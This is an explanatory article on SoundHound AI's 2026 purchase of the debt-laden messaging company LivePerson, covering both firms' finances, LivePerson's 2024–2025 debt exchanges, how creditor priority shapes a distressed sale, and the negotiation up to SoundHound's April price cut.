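# SoundHound AI's acquisition of LivePerson

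## The two companies before the deal

SoundHound AI, a California company that makes voice assistants for businesses, bought LivePerson, a New York company whose software carries messages between large companies and their customers. The announced price for LivePerson's shares was $43 million. SoundHound also issued about $261 million of its own stock to cancel LivePerson's secured debt at a discount. The companies signed the deal on April 21, 2026, and closed it on September 4.

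Both companies sell to contact centers, the departments that handle a business's customer calls and messages. LivePerson entered that market from typed chat, and SoundHound from speech. When it announced the purchase, SoundHound AI (2026) said voice AI was one of the features LivePerson's customers requested most often.

### LivePerson up to the end of 2023

Robert LoCascio founded LivePerson in 1995. Its service started in November 1998 as live chat for websites. A shopper typed a question into a small window, and an employee of the shop typed back. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq in April 2000, shortly before the dot-com crash. The shares sold for $8 each, according to Coverager's *SoundHound AI to acquire LivePerson in a $43 million all-stock deal*. LivePerson added a listing in Tel Aviv in 2011.

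By 2023 LivePerson's main product was the Conversational Cloud. According to the company's *Form 10-K* (annual report) for that year, the product gathers messages from a business's website, app, text messages and social networks onto a single screen for the staff who answer them. Callers waiting on hold can also switch to messaging. Because a messaging conversation can pause for an hour and then resume, one employee can keep dozens open at once, by LivePerson's own figures, compared with two to four live chats or one phone call. LivePerson sold the product mainly on this saving in labor. From 2018 the company also offered its own AI for building bots, programs that answer routine messages without an employee.

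LivePerson's customers were companies, including HSBC, Virgin Media and Burberry, and consumers paid nothing. No customer accounted for as much as a tenth of revenue. Customers signed subscriptions for a year or longer and paid monthly, quarterly or annually in advance, and part of the revenue varied with use. For some larger customers, LivePerson instead supplied call-center workers through outside vendors and charged a fixed fee for each order placed through its software. It also earned separate income from setup, advice and support. The average large or mid-sized customer brought in about $610,000 in 2023, up from $545,000 in 2022.

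LivePerson's total revenue rose from $469.6 million in 2021 to $514.8 million in 2022, then dropped to $402.0 million in 2023. About $35 million of the $45 million increase in 2022 came from professional services, mainly for building a platform for a joint venture called Claire. Most of the rest came from companies LivePerson had bought in 2021. Revenue that depended on how much customers used the software fell by $21.7 million in 2022.

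Three changes account for nearly all of LivePerson's revenue decline in 2023. Its joint-venture work wound down, reducing revenue by $34.9 million. It also sold Kasamba, a website where consumers pay for advice by chat, losing about another $30 million in annual revenue. Usage revenue fell by a further $40.8 million. In its fourth-quarter report, LivePerson (2024) attributed the decline to leaving low-margin and secondary lines of business.

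That explanation covers much of 2023 but not what came next. For every $100 that large and mid-sized customers had paid for the Conversational Cloud a year earlier, LivePerson now collected about $95 after upgrades and cancellations, below its target of $105 to $115. Customers were also canceling with less notice. The company forecast 2024 revenue of $300 million to $315 million, a fall of 20 to 24 percent excluding Kasamba from the comparison. The summary in MarketBeat's *LivePerson Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* lists unexpected cancellations and fading pandemic demand among the reasons for the weak start to 2024.

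During 2022, LivePerson cut more than $80 million from its annual costs (LivePerson, 2023), and in 2023 it cut sales and marketing spending by 41 percent. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, helped reduce costs because the newest ones could build a bot in minutes, and LivePerson let go of staff who had done that work by hand. Competitors had access to the same models, as did customers who preferred to build their own tools. LivePerson's net loss narrowed from $225.7 million in 2022 to $100.4 million in 2023, by which time it had lost a total of $857 million since its founding.

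LivePerson's cash fell from $391.8 million to $210.8 million during 2023, mostly because it spent $149.7 million buying back convertible notes before they came due. It still had notes due in 2024 and 2026, and it warned investors that it might not be able to refinance them. From 2024 it exchanged much of this debt for the secured notes that SoundHound later had to buy out.

LivePerson's share price had peaked during the pandemic. LivePerson's *Amendment No. 1 to 2022 Annual Report on Form 10-K* puts the value of the shares held by outside investors at $987 million at the end of June 2022. A year later they were worth $314 million. Dividing these values by the average number of shares in each year gives a fall from roughly $13 to $4 a share. The price of around $3 that Coverager gave for spring 2026 isn't directly comparable, because LivePerson had merged its shares into far fewer in the meantime.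 It had 88 million shares in February 2024 and about 13 million in 2026.

### SoundHound up to early 2026

Keyvan Mohajer, Majid Emami and James Hom started SoundHound in 2005, under the name Melodis, soon after leaving Stanford. Their first success was a phone app that identifies songs, with more than 300 million downloads since its launch in 2009. They also worked on speech, and in 2015 they introduced Houndify, a set of tools that other companies can use to build voice assistants.

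SoundHound went public in April 2022 at a valuation of $2.1 billion by merging with a shell company already listed on Nasdaq. The merger raised much less money than planned. SoundHound laid off a tenth of its staff that November and about half of those who remained in January 2023. Its recovery after that depended on three markets.

Carmakers were SoundHound's oldest group of customers. They put its software into their vehicles under their own brands, so that a driver says "Hey Peugeot", and pay royalties based on the number of cars, on use or on duration. Restaurants pay a subscription for software that takes orders by phone, at kiosks and at drive-through windows. SoundHound gained its call center customers, who also pay subscriptions, largely through acquisitions. It also planned to let drivers order dinner by talking to the car, charge the restaurant for each order and share the fee with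 the carmaker. According to SoundHound AI's *Form 10-K* for 2025, this had not yet produced any revenue; the only income of that type came from the music app, mainly from advertising.

SoundHound made four acquisitions before LivePerson:

| Company | Business | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNQ3 | Voice ordering for restaurants | Announced December 2023 | $25 million |
| Allset | Marketplace for restaurant orders | June 2024 | None announced |
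| Amelia | AI agents for large companies | August 2024 | About $85 million |
| Interactions | Automated customer service by voice and text | September 2025 | About $60 million in cash, up to $25 million more later |

Amelia, a platform for AI agents, mattered most to the later LivePerson deal. AI agents can complete a task, such as changing a booking, while older bots could only answer questions about it. SoundHound released Amelia 7, a new version of the platform, in 2025. Buying Interactions brought SoundHound more large customers in insurance, technology and car manufacturing. The price of Interactions is in the merger notice reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a data service on listed companies.

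SoundHound paid for its growth mostly with its own stock, either by giving shares to sellers or by selling shares to raise cash. In 2024, the year it bought Amelia, its acquisitions used only $12 million in cash, net of the cash held by the companies it acquired. It bought Interactions with cash, but much of its cash came from selling new shares. These sales raised $407 million in 2024 and $202 million in 2025, according to edgar.tools, a site that tabulates company filings.

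Investors valued SoundHound so highly that it could easily pay for acquisitions with new stock. In mid-2025, the shares held by outside investors were worth about $3.6 billion, some 21 times that year's revenue. LivePerson's equivalent shares in mid-2023 were worth less than that year's revenue. At SoundHound's mid-2025 share price of $10.73, a $100 million purchase paid for in new stock would have increased the number of shares by little more than 2 percent.

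Part of what SoundHound owed for past acquisitions consisted of shares that the sellers would receive later if they met certain conditions. Accounting rules treat such a promise as a debt, and the company must revalue it every quarter at the current share price. When the stock rises, the debt grows and the company books a loss; when the stock falls, it books a gain. The effect on SoundHound's results was enormous, as the figures from SoundHound AI (2026) show:

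| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 84.7 | 168.9 |
| Net loss | 350.7 | 14.0 |
| Effect of revaluing shares promised to sellers | −222.7 | +163.1 |
| Net loss without that effect | 128.0 | 177.1 |
| Cash used in running the business | 108.9 | 98.2 |

The $14 million loss for 2025, which Constellation Research's *SoundHound AI buys LivePerson for $43 million, builds enterprise customer base* (2026) quoted when the deal was announced, makes the business look closer to breaking even than it was, because without the revaluation the loss grew. SoundHound preferred a measure that also leaves out depreciation, employee stock compensation and acquisition costs. By that measure, the loss shrank from $69.1 million to $53.9 million. The cash figure is probably the most useful. The company was spending about $100 million a year more than its operations brought in. Revenue doubled, but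 some of the increase came from Amelia, whose sales were included for less than five months of 2024 and all of 2025.

At the end of 2025 SoundHound had $248 million in cash and no debt.

### How an automated service conversation works

A customer who wants to move a sofa delivery from Thursday to Saturday can phone the shop or send it a message, and software can handle either.

If she phones, the software has to turn sound into words. A speech recognizer compares the audio with patterns learned from many recorded voices and weighs possible words by how likely they are to occur together. Noise, accents and names all cause errors. SoundHound gives the example of a driver who wants Hoch Street and gets directions to Hawk Street. Usually, the recognizer finishes its transcript before other software interprets it, so a wrong word can cause errors in every later step. SoundHound AI says its system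 transcribes and interprets the sentence while the caller is still speaking, and uses the likely meaning to correct the words. The company credits this design with faster and more accurate replies. Typed messages don't need speech recognition, though they can contain spelling mistakes.

Next the software works out the customer's intent (change a delivery) and the details (which order, which day). Older systems sort each message into one of a fixed list of intents, which staff have to write and maintain. LivePerson sold a tool of this type that classifies the intent again at every turn, since people change their minds partway through. Large language models handle unexpected phrasing better, but they can give confident answers with no basis in fact. SoundHound therefore combines them with live data on things like flight times and weather.

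If a detail is missing, the software asks for it. It then needs a connection to the shop's own systems to check the caller's identity, look up the order, find out whether a van is free on Saturday and enter the new date. Without that connection, it can only give general information, such as the delivery policy. These connections take time to build and differ from one customer to the next, which is one reason large companies are reluctant to change suppliers. In restaurants, the software connects to the system that rings up orders. In insurance, the French wholesaler Apivia Courtage uses Amelia 7 to verify callers, update contracts and schedule meetings, according to Coverager.

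The answer goes back as text or synthetic speech. Timing matters far more on the phone, because two seconds of silence feel like a dropped line there but go unnoticed in a message thread.

Software has to pass some conversations to a person, such as when the customer asks for one, when the software fails twice to identify the request, or when a shop allows only staff to approve refunds. In a good handover, the employee sees the conversation so far and the customer does not have to start again. LivePerson built much of its product around these handovers. Its software flags conversations in which the customer sounds upset and suggests replies that the employee can send or edit. The edits improve later suggestions, and once the suggestions reach an accuracy level set by the client company, the software can send them without anyone checking.

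The containment rate is the share of conversations that finish without a human agent. If a bot handles 1,000 conversations and passes 380 of them to staff, containment is 62 percent. Buyers of these systems watch this rate closely because every contained conversation saves an employee's time, and SoundHound AI listed better containment among the benefits it promised LivePerson's customers. The rate can be misleading, because a company that counts only handovers will record a customer who gives up and closes the window as a success.

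### Who gets paid when a company in debt is sold

Understanding the price of LivePerson requires a few finance terms, which are easiest to explain with a small invented company called Tidewater Chat. It has 10 million shares that trade at 50 cents each. It has $10 million in the bank and has borrowed $90 million in three different ways.

Tidewater's equity value, the amount a buyer pays for all its shares, is $5 million. A headline could correctly say that Tidewater sold for $5 million, but the company still owes its debts after the sale. A buyer that also repays every lender in full spends $95 million in total and receives the company's $10 million in cash. The net price of the whole business, called its enterprise value, is therefore $85 million.

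Tidewater has three kinds of debt, which give lenders different claims. It owes $40 million on first lien notes, whose holders have the first right to its assets if it does not pay. It owes $30 million on second lien notes, whose holders have a claim on the same assets once the first lien notes are paid off. The last $20 million is in convertible notes, which carry no lien.

LivePerson's 2026 convertible notes paid no interest and fell due in December 2026. The holder of a convertible note can exchange it for a fixed number of shares or wait to be repaid in cash. Lenders give up interest in return for the chance to profit if the stock rises. For example, if a $1,000 note can be exchanged for 50 shares and the shares climb to $30, the holder can take shares worth $1,500, and the company doesn't have to repay the $1,000. If the shares fall to 50 cents, the 50 shares are worth $25, so the holder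 waits for the due date and asks for the $1,000. Convertible notes are therefore cheap for a company whose stock rises, but a company whose stock has collapsed has to repay them in full.

Now suppose Tidewater cannot pay and has to be sold, and that the liens cover everything it owns. The lenders line up in order, and each group collects in full before the next gets anything. Three possible totals, cash included, give these results:

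| Money available | First lien ($40m) | Second lien ($30m) | Convertible notes ($20m) | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $40m | $20m | 0 | 0 |
| $85 million | $40m | $30m | $15m | 0 |
| $100 million | $40m | $30m | $20m | $10m |

This order applies in a bankruptcy. In a negotiated sale, the parties can agree to a different split. Shareholders vote on a merger, and at $60 million they would receive nothing and have no reason to approve it. The second lien holders might then accept $18 million instead of $20 million, leaving $2 million for the shareholders, if they expect a bankruptcy to cost them more than the $2 million they give up, through legal fees and lost customers.

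LivePerson's sale departed from the strict order in which creditors are paid in full before shareholders receive anything. The secured noteholders, who ranked ahead of the shareholders, accepted stock worth less than their claims. LivePerson's *Proxy Statement*, which presented the deal to shareholders, lists their part as $42.8 million, or about $3.33 a share, mostly in SoundHound stock. The deal needed the votes of a majority of all outstanding shares. SoundHound put LivePerson's enterprise value at $250 million.

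## LivePerson's debt and SoundHound's first approaches, 2024 to September 2025

At the start of 2024, LivePerson owed $517.5 million on its 2026 convertible notes. That was more than twice its cash and more than its 2023 revenue, which had fallen 22 percent. The notes could be converted into shares only at about $75 each, far above the market price, so LivePerson would have to repay holders in cash in December 2026 or persuade them to accept something else.

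In January 2024 LivePerson's board appointed John Sabino as chief executive to turn the company around. He was to bring in new managers, cut costs, keep more customers, develop new products and deal with the debt. The debt soon became the most urgent problem because it was causing LivePerson to lose sales.

### How the debt cost LivePerson customers

In the first quarter of 2024, customers repeatedly asked how LivePerson would refinance the notes, according to the proxy statement LivePerson sent shareholders in July 2026. Existing and prospective customers hesitated to sign contracts. Large companies often commit to such software for three to five years and connect it to their own systems. A three-year contract signed in early 2024 would run past December 2026, and if LivePerson failed at that point, the customer would have to replace its messaging system quickly. Each customer that left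 also reduced the revenue available to repay the notes, which gave the remaining customers more reason to worry.

The problem grew as the due date approached. LivePerson's finance chief, John Collins, said on the *LPSN Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it was "a key agenda item for nearly every enterprise buyer" in the first half of 2025.

All of this evidence comes from LivePerson's management, for whom debt was a more comfortable explanation than an uncompetitive product. On the same call, Sabino and Collins also blamed a weak economy, slow approval of AI purchases and small new competitors selling AI bots. Collins argued that these causes were connected, since a buyer who doubts a supplier's finances is more likely to look at its competitors. In February 2024, LivePerson had attributed its 2023 decline to its exit from low-margin businesses, but its 2026 proxy statement mainly cited cancellations,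 smaller orders and competition.

### The exchange with Lynrock Lake

In March 2024 LivePerson hired the investment bank Lazard to look for ways to refinance. In May it reached an agreement with Lynrock Lake, an investment fund that was the largest holder of its notes. Under the terms in LivePerson's *Form 8-K* (2024), Lynrock exchanged $146.0 million of 2026 convertible notes for $100 million of first lien notes due in 2029. It bought another $50 million of first lien notes for cash when the deal closed on June 3, and another $50 million that December. In total, LivePerson received $100 million in cash and owed Lynrock $200 million, secured on nearly all of LivePerson's assets.

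Lynrock also received ten-year warrants, which gave it the right to buy about 11 percent of the company at 75 cents a share.

Lynrock could accept $100 million of new notes for $146 million of old ones because the old notes were worth much less than face value. Ten days after the closing, LivePerson bought back another $10.3 million of the old notes for $4.9 million, or 48 cents on the dollar. At that price, Lynrock's old notes would have been worth about $70 million. The old notes also paid no interest, while the new first lien notes paid 10.83 percent a year, rising to 11.375 percent in December 2024 and 13 percent in December 2026. LivePerson paid more than a third of this interest in cash and added the rest to the debt, which reached $221.9 million by the end of 2025.

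LivePerson (2024) announced that the deal would reduce its debt at a discount, postpone repayment and raise money to reduce debt further. Lynrock restricted the new cash almost entirely to dealing with LivePerson's debts and required the company to keep at least $60 million of other cash at all times. It also allowed LivePerson to issue up to $150 million of lower-ranking debt. Collins later described the new cash and this permission as preparation for refinancing the remaining $361 million of 2026 convertible notes.

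The first lien notes were due in 2029, but they would fall due on September 15, 2026 if more than $60 million of the 2026 convertible notes remained on that date, 91 days before the convertible notes fell due. LivePerson would then owe Lynrock the principal plus the present value of the interest the notes would have earned through June 2029. A rough calculation from the terms puts the total at more than $300 million, three months before the $361 million of convertible notes came due. The clause protected Lynrock from having to wait until 2029 for repayment after LivePerson had spent its cash on the convertible notes. To keep the 2029 due date, LivePerson had to retire at least $301 million of the convertible notes by mid-September 2026.

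### SoundHound's approaches in 2024

Keyvan Mohajer, SoundHound's chief executive, first contacted Sabino in March 2024, the month LivePerson hired Lazard. Sabino acknowledged the message, but talks did not begin until June, after the Lynrock exchange closed. On July 24 SoundHound sent a non-binding letter proposing to buy LivePerson with SoundHound stock, but did not name a price.

LivePerson's board met two days later and discussed an obstacle in the Lynrock agreement. If control of LivePerson changed, Lynrock could demand immediate repayment of the face value and accrued interest. It could also demand a make-whole payment, which replaces lost interest, equal to 66 percent of the remaining interest through June 2029, again discounted. Lynrock held $150 million of first lien notes at the time, so by a rough calculation a buyer would have needed $200 million in cash, more than twice SoundHound's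 2024 revenue.

SoundHound's managers said they needed time to work out how to handle the repayment, and the two companies suspended their talks. LivePerson had made an agreement partly to reassure customers, but within two months that agreement had made the company much harder to buy. A buyer would also have had to deal with the $361 million of 2026 convertible notes.

### SoundHound's proposal of July 2025

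LivePerson's revenue fell another 22 percent in 2024, to $312.5 million. When it reported these results, LivePerson (2025) emphasized that new orders had risen for three consecutive quarters, and Sabino called the year "transformative". But the number of new customers signed per quarter fell from nine in the fourth quarter of 2024 to three in the second quarter of 2025 (LivePerson, 2025).

Early in 2025, LivePerson's board authorized talks with a group of investors who held about 95 percent of the remaining 2026 convertible notes. Preliminary discussions began in February and detailed negotiations in May. In June, LivePerson's managers also resumed contact with SoundHound. They had held exploratory talks with two other companies that year, but neither made an offer.

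SoundHound sent a second letter on July 21, 2025, this time with prices. It offered shareholders a 20 percent premium over LivePerson's July 16 closing price of $14.40, or $17.28 a share. These prices allow for a step LivePerson took that October, when it merged every 15 shares into one. LivePerson's *Form 10-Q* (2025) gives the number of shares and the cash needed to estimate the value of the whole proposal:

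| Group | What it held | What SoundHound proposed | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 6.4 million shares | SoundHound stock worth $17.28 a share | $111 million |
| Holders of 2026 convertible notes | $361 million | 40 percent of face value in cash | $144 million |
| Lynrock | About $214 million of first lien notes | Full face value in cash and stock, or in new SoundHound debt | $214 million |

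The total was about $470 million. Subtracting LivePerson's $162 million in cash gives an enterprise value of a little over $300 million. That cash would have been enough to pay the holders of the convertible notes.

The proposal depended on large concessions from lenders. Lynrock would have had to give up its make-whole payment, worth perhaps $70 million by then. The other noteholders would have received 40 cents on the dollar, less than the 45 cents or so at which LivePerson had valued their notes at the end of 2024, based on market prices. SoundHound said it was willing to discuss a different split between shareholders and noteholders. It also wanted 45 days of exclusive negotiations.

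The board decided to finish the debt exchange instead. Exclusivity would have forced LivePerson to end its talks with the noteholders just as they neared agreement, and the directors feared that those talks would be very hard to revive. They also considered SoundHound's proposal too preliminary and doubted that the lenders would accept it. Customers were still holding back because the debt was due in 2026. On July 29 LivePerson told SoundHound that it would not discuss the letter further until after its August earnings announcement. It announced both its earnings and the debt exchange on August 11.

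### The exchange of August 2025

The noteholders agreed to give up $341.1 million of 2026 convertible notes. In return, they received $45 million in cash, $115 million of second lien notes due in December 2029, and stock equal to 39 percent of the company, counting shares that LivePerson might issue later under warrants and employee awards. The second lien notes paid 10 percent interest, all of it added to the debt until March 2027.

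LivePerson did not have enough authorized shares to deliver all the stock at once, so it issued part of it as preferred stock. The preferred stock carried a 15 percent annual dividend, set to rise to 20 percent after a year, until shareholders authorized more common shares. They did so on October 2, and the preferred stock converted into common shares. Shares outstanding rose from 6.1 million to 12.0 million during 2025.

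LivePerson (2025) announced that the exchange captured $181 million of debt discount for shareholders. That figure is the $341.1 million of old notes minus the cash and the face value of the new ones, and it leaves out the stock the noteholders received. LivePerson valued the shares it issued in September at about $13.35 each in its accounts, so the noteholders' stock was worth about $70 million. Including that stock, the discount was about $111 million. The company also said, correctly, that its debt had fallen by $226 million, but it had spent $45 million of its cash to achieve this.

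The table shows what LivePerson owed before the two exchanges, after the exchange with Lynrock (middle column), and after the 2025 exchange (last column).

| $ million | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes due in 2024 | 72.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 convertible notes | 517.5 | 361.2 | 20.1 |
| First lien notes | 0 | 207.1 | 221.9 |
| Second lien notes | 0 | 0 | 115.0 |
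| Total debt | 590.0 | 568.3 | 357.0 |
| Cash | 210.8 | 183.2 | 95.0 |
| Debt minus cash | 379.2 | 385.1 | 262.0 |

LivePerson's net debt, meaning its debt minus its cash, was slightly higher at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. It fell in 2025, when the noteholders accepted stock for part of their claim. LivePerson's balance sheet shows a higher figure for the second lien notes, $182.0 million, because accounting rules required the company to include future interest and a possible repayment premium.

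The exchange closed on September 12, 2025. Only $20.1 million of 2026 convertible notes remained, so the first lien notes would no longer fall due early under the $60 million clause. However, the second lien notes were another obstacle to a sale, because their holders could demand at least 105 percent of face value plus interest if control of LivePerson changed. A buyer would now have to satisfy two groups of secured noteholders.

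### Results after the refinancing

Sabino said the refinancing resolved a concern he had been hearing, according to the transcript of the third-quarter call from LivePerson (2025). The results for the full year show how much business the company had already lost:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 402.0 | 312.5 | 243.7 |
| Revenue retained from each $100 a year earlier | About $95 | $82 | $78 |
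| Operating loss before write-downs ($ million) | 91.5 | 75.8 | 35.0 |
| Interest expense ($ million) | 4.9 | 14.5 | 31.5 |
| Net loss ($ million) | 100.4 | 134.3 | 67.2 |

The retention figures cover large and mid-sized customers. Average revenue from these customers rose to $680,000 in 2025, but LivePerson had fewer of them.

The turnaround was more successful at cutting costs. LivePerson reduced its staff from 948 to 615 during 2025, and its operating loss, before write-downs of past acquisitions and software, fell by more than half. But the cash used in running the business doubled, from $15.1 million to $30.4 million. The company was also moving its software to Google's cloud and adding generative AI features, which it used in more than 17 percent of conversations by mid-2025.

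The 2025 retention figure provides little evidence about the effect of the exchange, because most of the year had passed before the exchange closed. In March 2026 Collins reported strong renewals for the fourth quarter, but LivePerson (2026) still forecast that revenue would fall by 15 to 20 percent that year, to between $195 million and $207 million. In its annual report the same month, the company again named customers' doubts about its financial stability as a main reason for slow renewals. Those doubts were reasonable, since LivePerson still owed more than a year's revenue. The continuing decline therefore doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the debt and how much from the product.

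### The board's choice in hindsight

In April 2026 SoundHound agreed to pay about $3.33 per LivePerson share, 81 percent less than the $17.28 it had proposed nine months earlier. Measured by that difference, the board's decision cost holders of the 6.4 million shares that existed before the August exchange about $90 million.

However, shareholders might never have received $17.28. SoundHound had studied only LivePerson's public filings when it wrote the July letter, and it could have lowered its price after seeing more. The noteholders also had a better alternative in the August exchange. For every $100 of old notes, it gave them about $13 in cash, $21 in stock, and second lien notes that LivePerson valued at about $18 at the end of 2025. That is roughly $52, compared with the $40 SoundHound proposed. Matching the $52 would have cost SoundHound about $42 million more. If Lynrock had also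 insisted on its $70 million make-whole payment, the two amounts would have used up the $111 million meant for shareholders, unless SoundHound raised its total price. Lynrock might have waived some of that payment, but it had not agreed to do so.

The later fall in SoundHound's stock would have reduced what shareholders received, but it explains only part of the gap between $17.28 and $3.33. At SoundHound's mid-2025 price of $10.73, $17.28 would have bought about 1.6 of its shares. Those shares would have been worth a little over $11 at $7 each, the lowest price used to calculate the number of shares in the April 2026 deal. SoundHound's stock would have had to fall to about $2 for them to be worth only $3.33.

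A fairer criticism is that the board did little to find out whether SoundHound would improve its terms. SoundHound had offered to discuss how to divide the money, but LivePerson's account of the talks describes no counteroffer and no request to drop the exclusivity period. The first lien notes could not fall due early until September 2026, so there was a year to negotiate. But customers were deciding in the meantime whether to renew, and the board risked losing both deals. More than $600 million would then have fallen due within three months, and shareholders could have ended up with nothing.

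LivePerson's stock was worth about $13.35 a share when the exchange closed, only 7 percent less than on July 16, but it had dropped to $3.87 by the end of December. On September 9, three days before the exchange closed, the board authorized Lazard to contact possible buyers, including SoundHound.

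## The sale process and the negotiation, September 2025 to April 2026

LivePerson's directors decided to start a formal search for a buyer because the business was still struggling after two debt exchanges and large cost cuts. They chose Lazard to run the search because the bank already knew the company.

### The search for a buyer

Between September 2025 and the end of January 2026, Lazard contacted 66 possible buyers, both operating companies and investment firms, according to LivePerson's proxy statement. Seventeen of them, including SoundHound, signed confidentiality agreements. Lazard shared private figures on the business with those who signed and asked them for written proposals by November 20. On that day, it told the board that it had received none and expected none.

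Four parties had shown some interest. One had informally mentioned a price well below the face value of LivePerson's debt. The other three said they would not bid but wanted to be told if LivePerson received a credible offer. Lazard called all four again in late January and early February, after SoundHound had made an offer, and they all declined to resume talks. Three of them said they would have offered at most about $150 million to $200 million if they had bid.

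Those figures were not binding, so they are only a rough guide to what LivePerson was worth to other buyers. The lack of written offers is better evidence. LivePerson had an interest in making the search look thorough because it wanted shareholders to approve the sale, but if the business had been worth much more than its debts, at least one of 66 parties would probably have made a written offer.

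SoundHound was slow to commit too. Its finance chief, Nitesh Sharan, met John Collins of LivePerson on October 3 to discuss how to bring the secured noteholders into a deal. On October 13, Lazard asked SoundHound's bank, Barclays, whether the interest was genuine. SoundHound's managers met LivePerson's on November 18 but let the November 20 deadline pass. They then asked about LivePerson's largest customers, and the two sides reviewed those accounts on December 23. SoundHound lost nothing by waiting because there was no rival bidder. It sent its offer on January 21, 2026.

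### SoundHound's January offer

SoundHound offered $3.75 for each LivePerson share, 25 percent more than the previous day's closing price of $3.00. For 12.8 million shares, including those LivePerson might still have to issue, that came to about $48 million. The offer also set an amount for each group of lenders:

| Group | Face value of notes | SoundHound's offer | Offer per $100 of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
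| Lynrock (first lien notes) | $221.9 million | $200 million in stock | $90 |
| Second lien noteholders | $115.0 million | $90 million in stock | $78 |
| Holders of 2026 convertible notes | $20.1 million | $20.1 million in cash | $100 |
| Shareholders | None | $48 million in stock | None |
| Total | $357.0 million | About $358 million | |

SoundHound required LivePerson to have at least $74 million in cash at closing. Subtracting that cash from the $358 million gives the enterprise value of $284 million.

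The holders of the convertible notes had no lien, but only they would have received full face value, probably because the amount was small and due in December anyway, so negotiating over it would have saved little.

LivePerson told its shareholders that SoundHound's price of $284 million was far below the $357 million it owed on its notes. The comparison exaggerates the gap because only the price is net of cash. With the same $74 million of cash subtracted, the notes came to $283 million, almost exactly SoundHound's price. The bigger problem was that if LivePerson changed hands, lenders could demand unpaid interest, Lynrock's make-whole payment and the premium on the second lien notes on top of face value. LivePerson later estimated that, with these included, it would owe about $350 million, net of cash, at a closing in the third quarter of 2026. That was $66 million more than SoundHound's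 price, without counting any payment to shareholders.

SoundHound's price for the whole business had not fallen much since July 2025, when its proposal implied an enterprise value of a little over $300 million. But the shareholders' part had dropped from about $111 million to $48 million, and it was now split among twice as many shares. Their part fell mainly because LivePerson had less cash to put toward paying its lenders, down from $162 million in July to only $74 million in the January offer. LivePerson had spent $45 million of the difference on the August exchange.

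### The noteholders' counter-demand

LivePerson's board met the day after the offer arrived and authorized managers to ask the secured noteholders to accept less than their contracts entitled them to. Within a week, Lynrock asked for about $238 million and the second lien noteholders asked for $115 million, the full face value of their notes. Lynrock's figure was $16 million more than the face value of its notes, so it included part of its make-whole payment.

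Together they asked for $63 million more than SoundHound had offered. If the shareholders had kept their $48 million, the enterprise value would have risen to about $347 million. Lazard passed the demand to Barclays on February 2, and SoundHound rejected it.

SoundHound had said in its January letter that it was willing to discuss how to divide the money between shareholders and noteholders. It would not increase the total, so LivePerson's managers and the noteholders spent February bargaining over how to split it.

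### Why each side had a reason to agree

LivePerson's shareholders could receive something only if the secured noteholders gave up part of their claims. The board also feared that without a sale, Nasdaq might delist LivePerson's stock if the business got worse. Delisting would oblige LivePerson to offer to buy back all its notes, which it could not afford, and a bankruptcy would almost certainly leave shareholders with nothing.

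The shareholders' vote on the merger gave them some bargaining power. Lenders might have taken control without that vote through a bankruptcy, but a bankruptcy would have given customers who already doubted LivePerson's finances another reason to leave. The shareholders' roughly $40 million was, in effect, the cost of avoiding bankruptcy.

LivePerson explained its board's reasons at length but not the noteholders', so those have to be inferred from the numbers. The second lien noteholders had the clearest interest in a deal, since SoundHound was offering them $90 million. If another buyer had paid $200 million for the business and LivePerson still had $74 million in cash, Lynrock would have taken at least $222 million of the $274 million total, leaving no more than $52 million for the second lien noteholders. At a price of $150 million, they would have received about $2 million.

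Lynrock's decision is harder to explain. It was first in line to be repaid, and even a $150 million sale would have just covered the face value of its notes, provided LivePerson still had its cash. But nobody had made such an offer, and LivePerson had little prospect of repaying the notes from its own earnings. Its managers' projections imply that the business would generate less than $12 million before interest between April 2026 and the end of 2029, while at least $337 million of secured notes came due in 2029. Lynrock could take $200 million of SoundHound stock, which it could sell on the market, or keep lending to a shrinking company that would probably need to refinance again.

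The lenders also differed in how much they stood to gain from the money going to shareholders. Lynrock's warrants let it buy LivePerson stock at $11.25 a share, adjusted for the October 2025 reverse stock split, so they were worthless at $3.75. The second lien noteholders had received stock in the August exchange, and any who still held it would also be paid as shareholders.

The $284 million price was only slightly more than LivePerson's 2025 revenue, and SoundHound, the only bidder, could pay most of it in new stock. But it needed the shareholders' votes to complete the merger, and it needed the lenders to accept less than they could claim because it could not afford to pay them in full.

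### The March letter of intent

On February 24, LivePerson's managers and the secured noteholders tentatively agreed on how to divide the proceeds. Lynrock would receive $200 million, as SoundHound had proposed, and the second lien noteholders would receive $95 million instead of $90 million. The extra $5 million came from the shareholders, whose portion fell to about $43 million. The noteholders also capped the shareholders' premium at 20 percent over the market price just before the announcement. The enterprise value stayed at $284 million.

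SoundHound then proposed to price its stock at the average shortly before closing, within limits of 25 percent in either direction. Under the January offer, the number of shares depended on SoundHound's stock price before signing, so LivePerson's investors would have lost money if the stock fell before closing.

In late February, during these talks, an investment firm told Sabino that a company it owned might want to combine with LivePerson. A working group of directors considered this on March 6 and decided not to pursue it. Lazard thought the other company was the wrong size to buy LivePerson, the firm had not examined LivePerson's business, and SoundHound refused to go further unless LivePerson negotiated with it alone. LivePerson was still free to talk to others, so the directors could have asked for a written proposal. But a new bidder would also have had to satisfy the noteholders,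 and the directors risked losing the only offer they had.

On March 9, LivePerson and SoundHound signed a letter of intent setting out the proposed terms. LivePerson agreed to 30 days of exclusive negotiations, down from the 45 SoundHound had wanted in January. The period would extend automatically while talks continued, unless either company gave notice to end it.

Under the letter, SoundHound could reduce the price if LivePerson seemed likely to have less than $74 million in cash at closing. In its first draft of the merger agreement, sent on March 17, SoundHound also reserved the right to revisit the financial terms after examining LivePerson's finances. LivePerson's managers had considered pressing for better terms before signing the letter but concluded that this might drive SoundHound away.

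### The April price cut

LivePerson opened its confidential records to SoundHound on March 16. SoundHound concentrated on how many customers were leaving and on LivePerson's monthly cash forecasts.

On April 1 LivePerson's managers told SoundHound that a large customer, which LivePerson did not name publicly, had given notice that it would not renew its contract. On April 14 LivePerson reported that it had lost more customers in the first quarter than it had forecast in the records it gave SoundHound earlier. Barclays sent SoundHound's new terms the same day. They reduced the enterprise value by 12 percent, from $284 million to $250 million. They also replaced the 25 percent limits on the stock price with fixed limits of $7 and $12, and cut the purchase price by one dollar for each dollar that LivePerson's cash fell short at closing.

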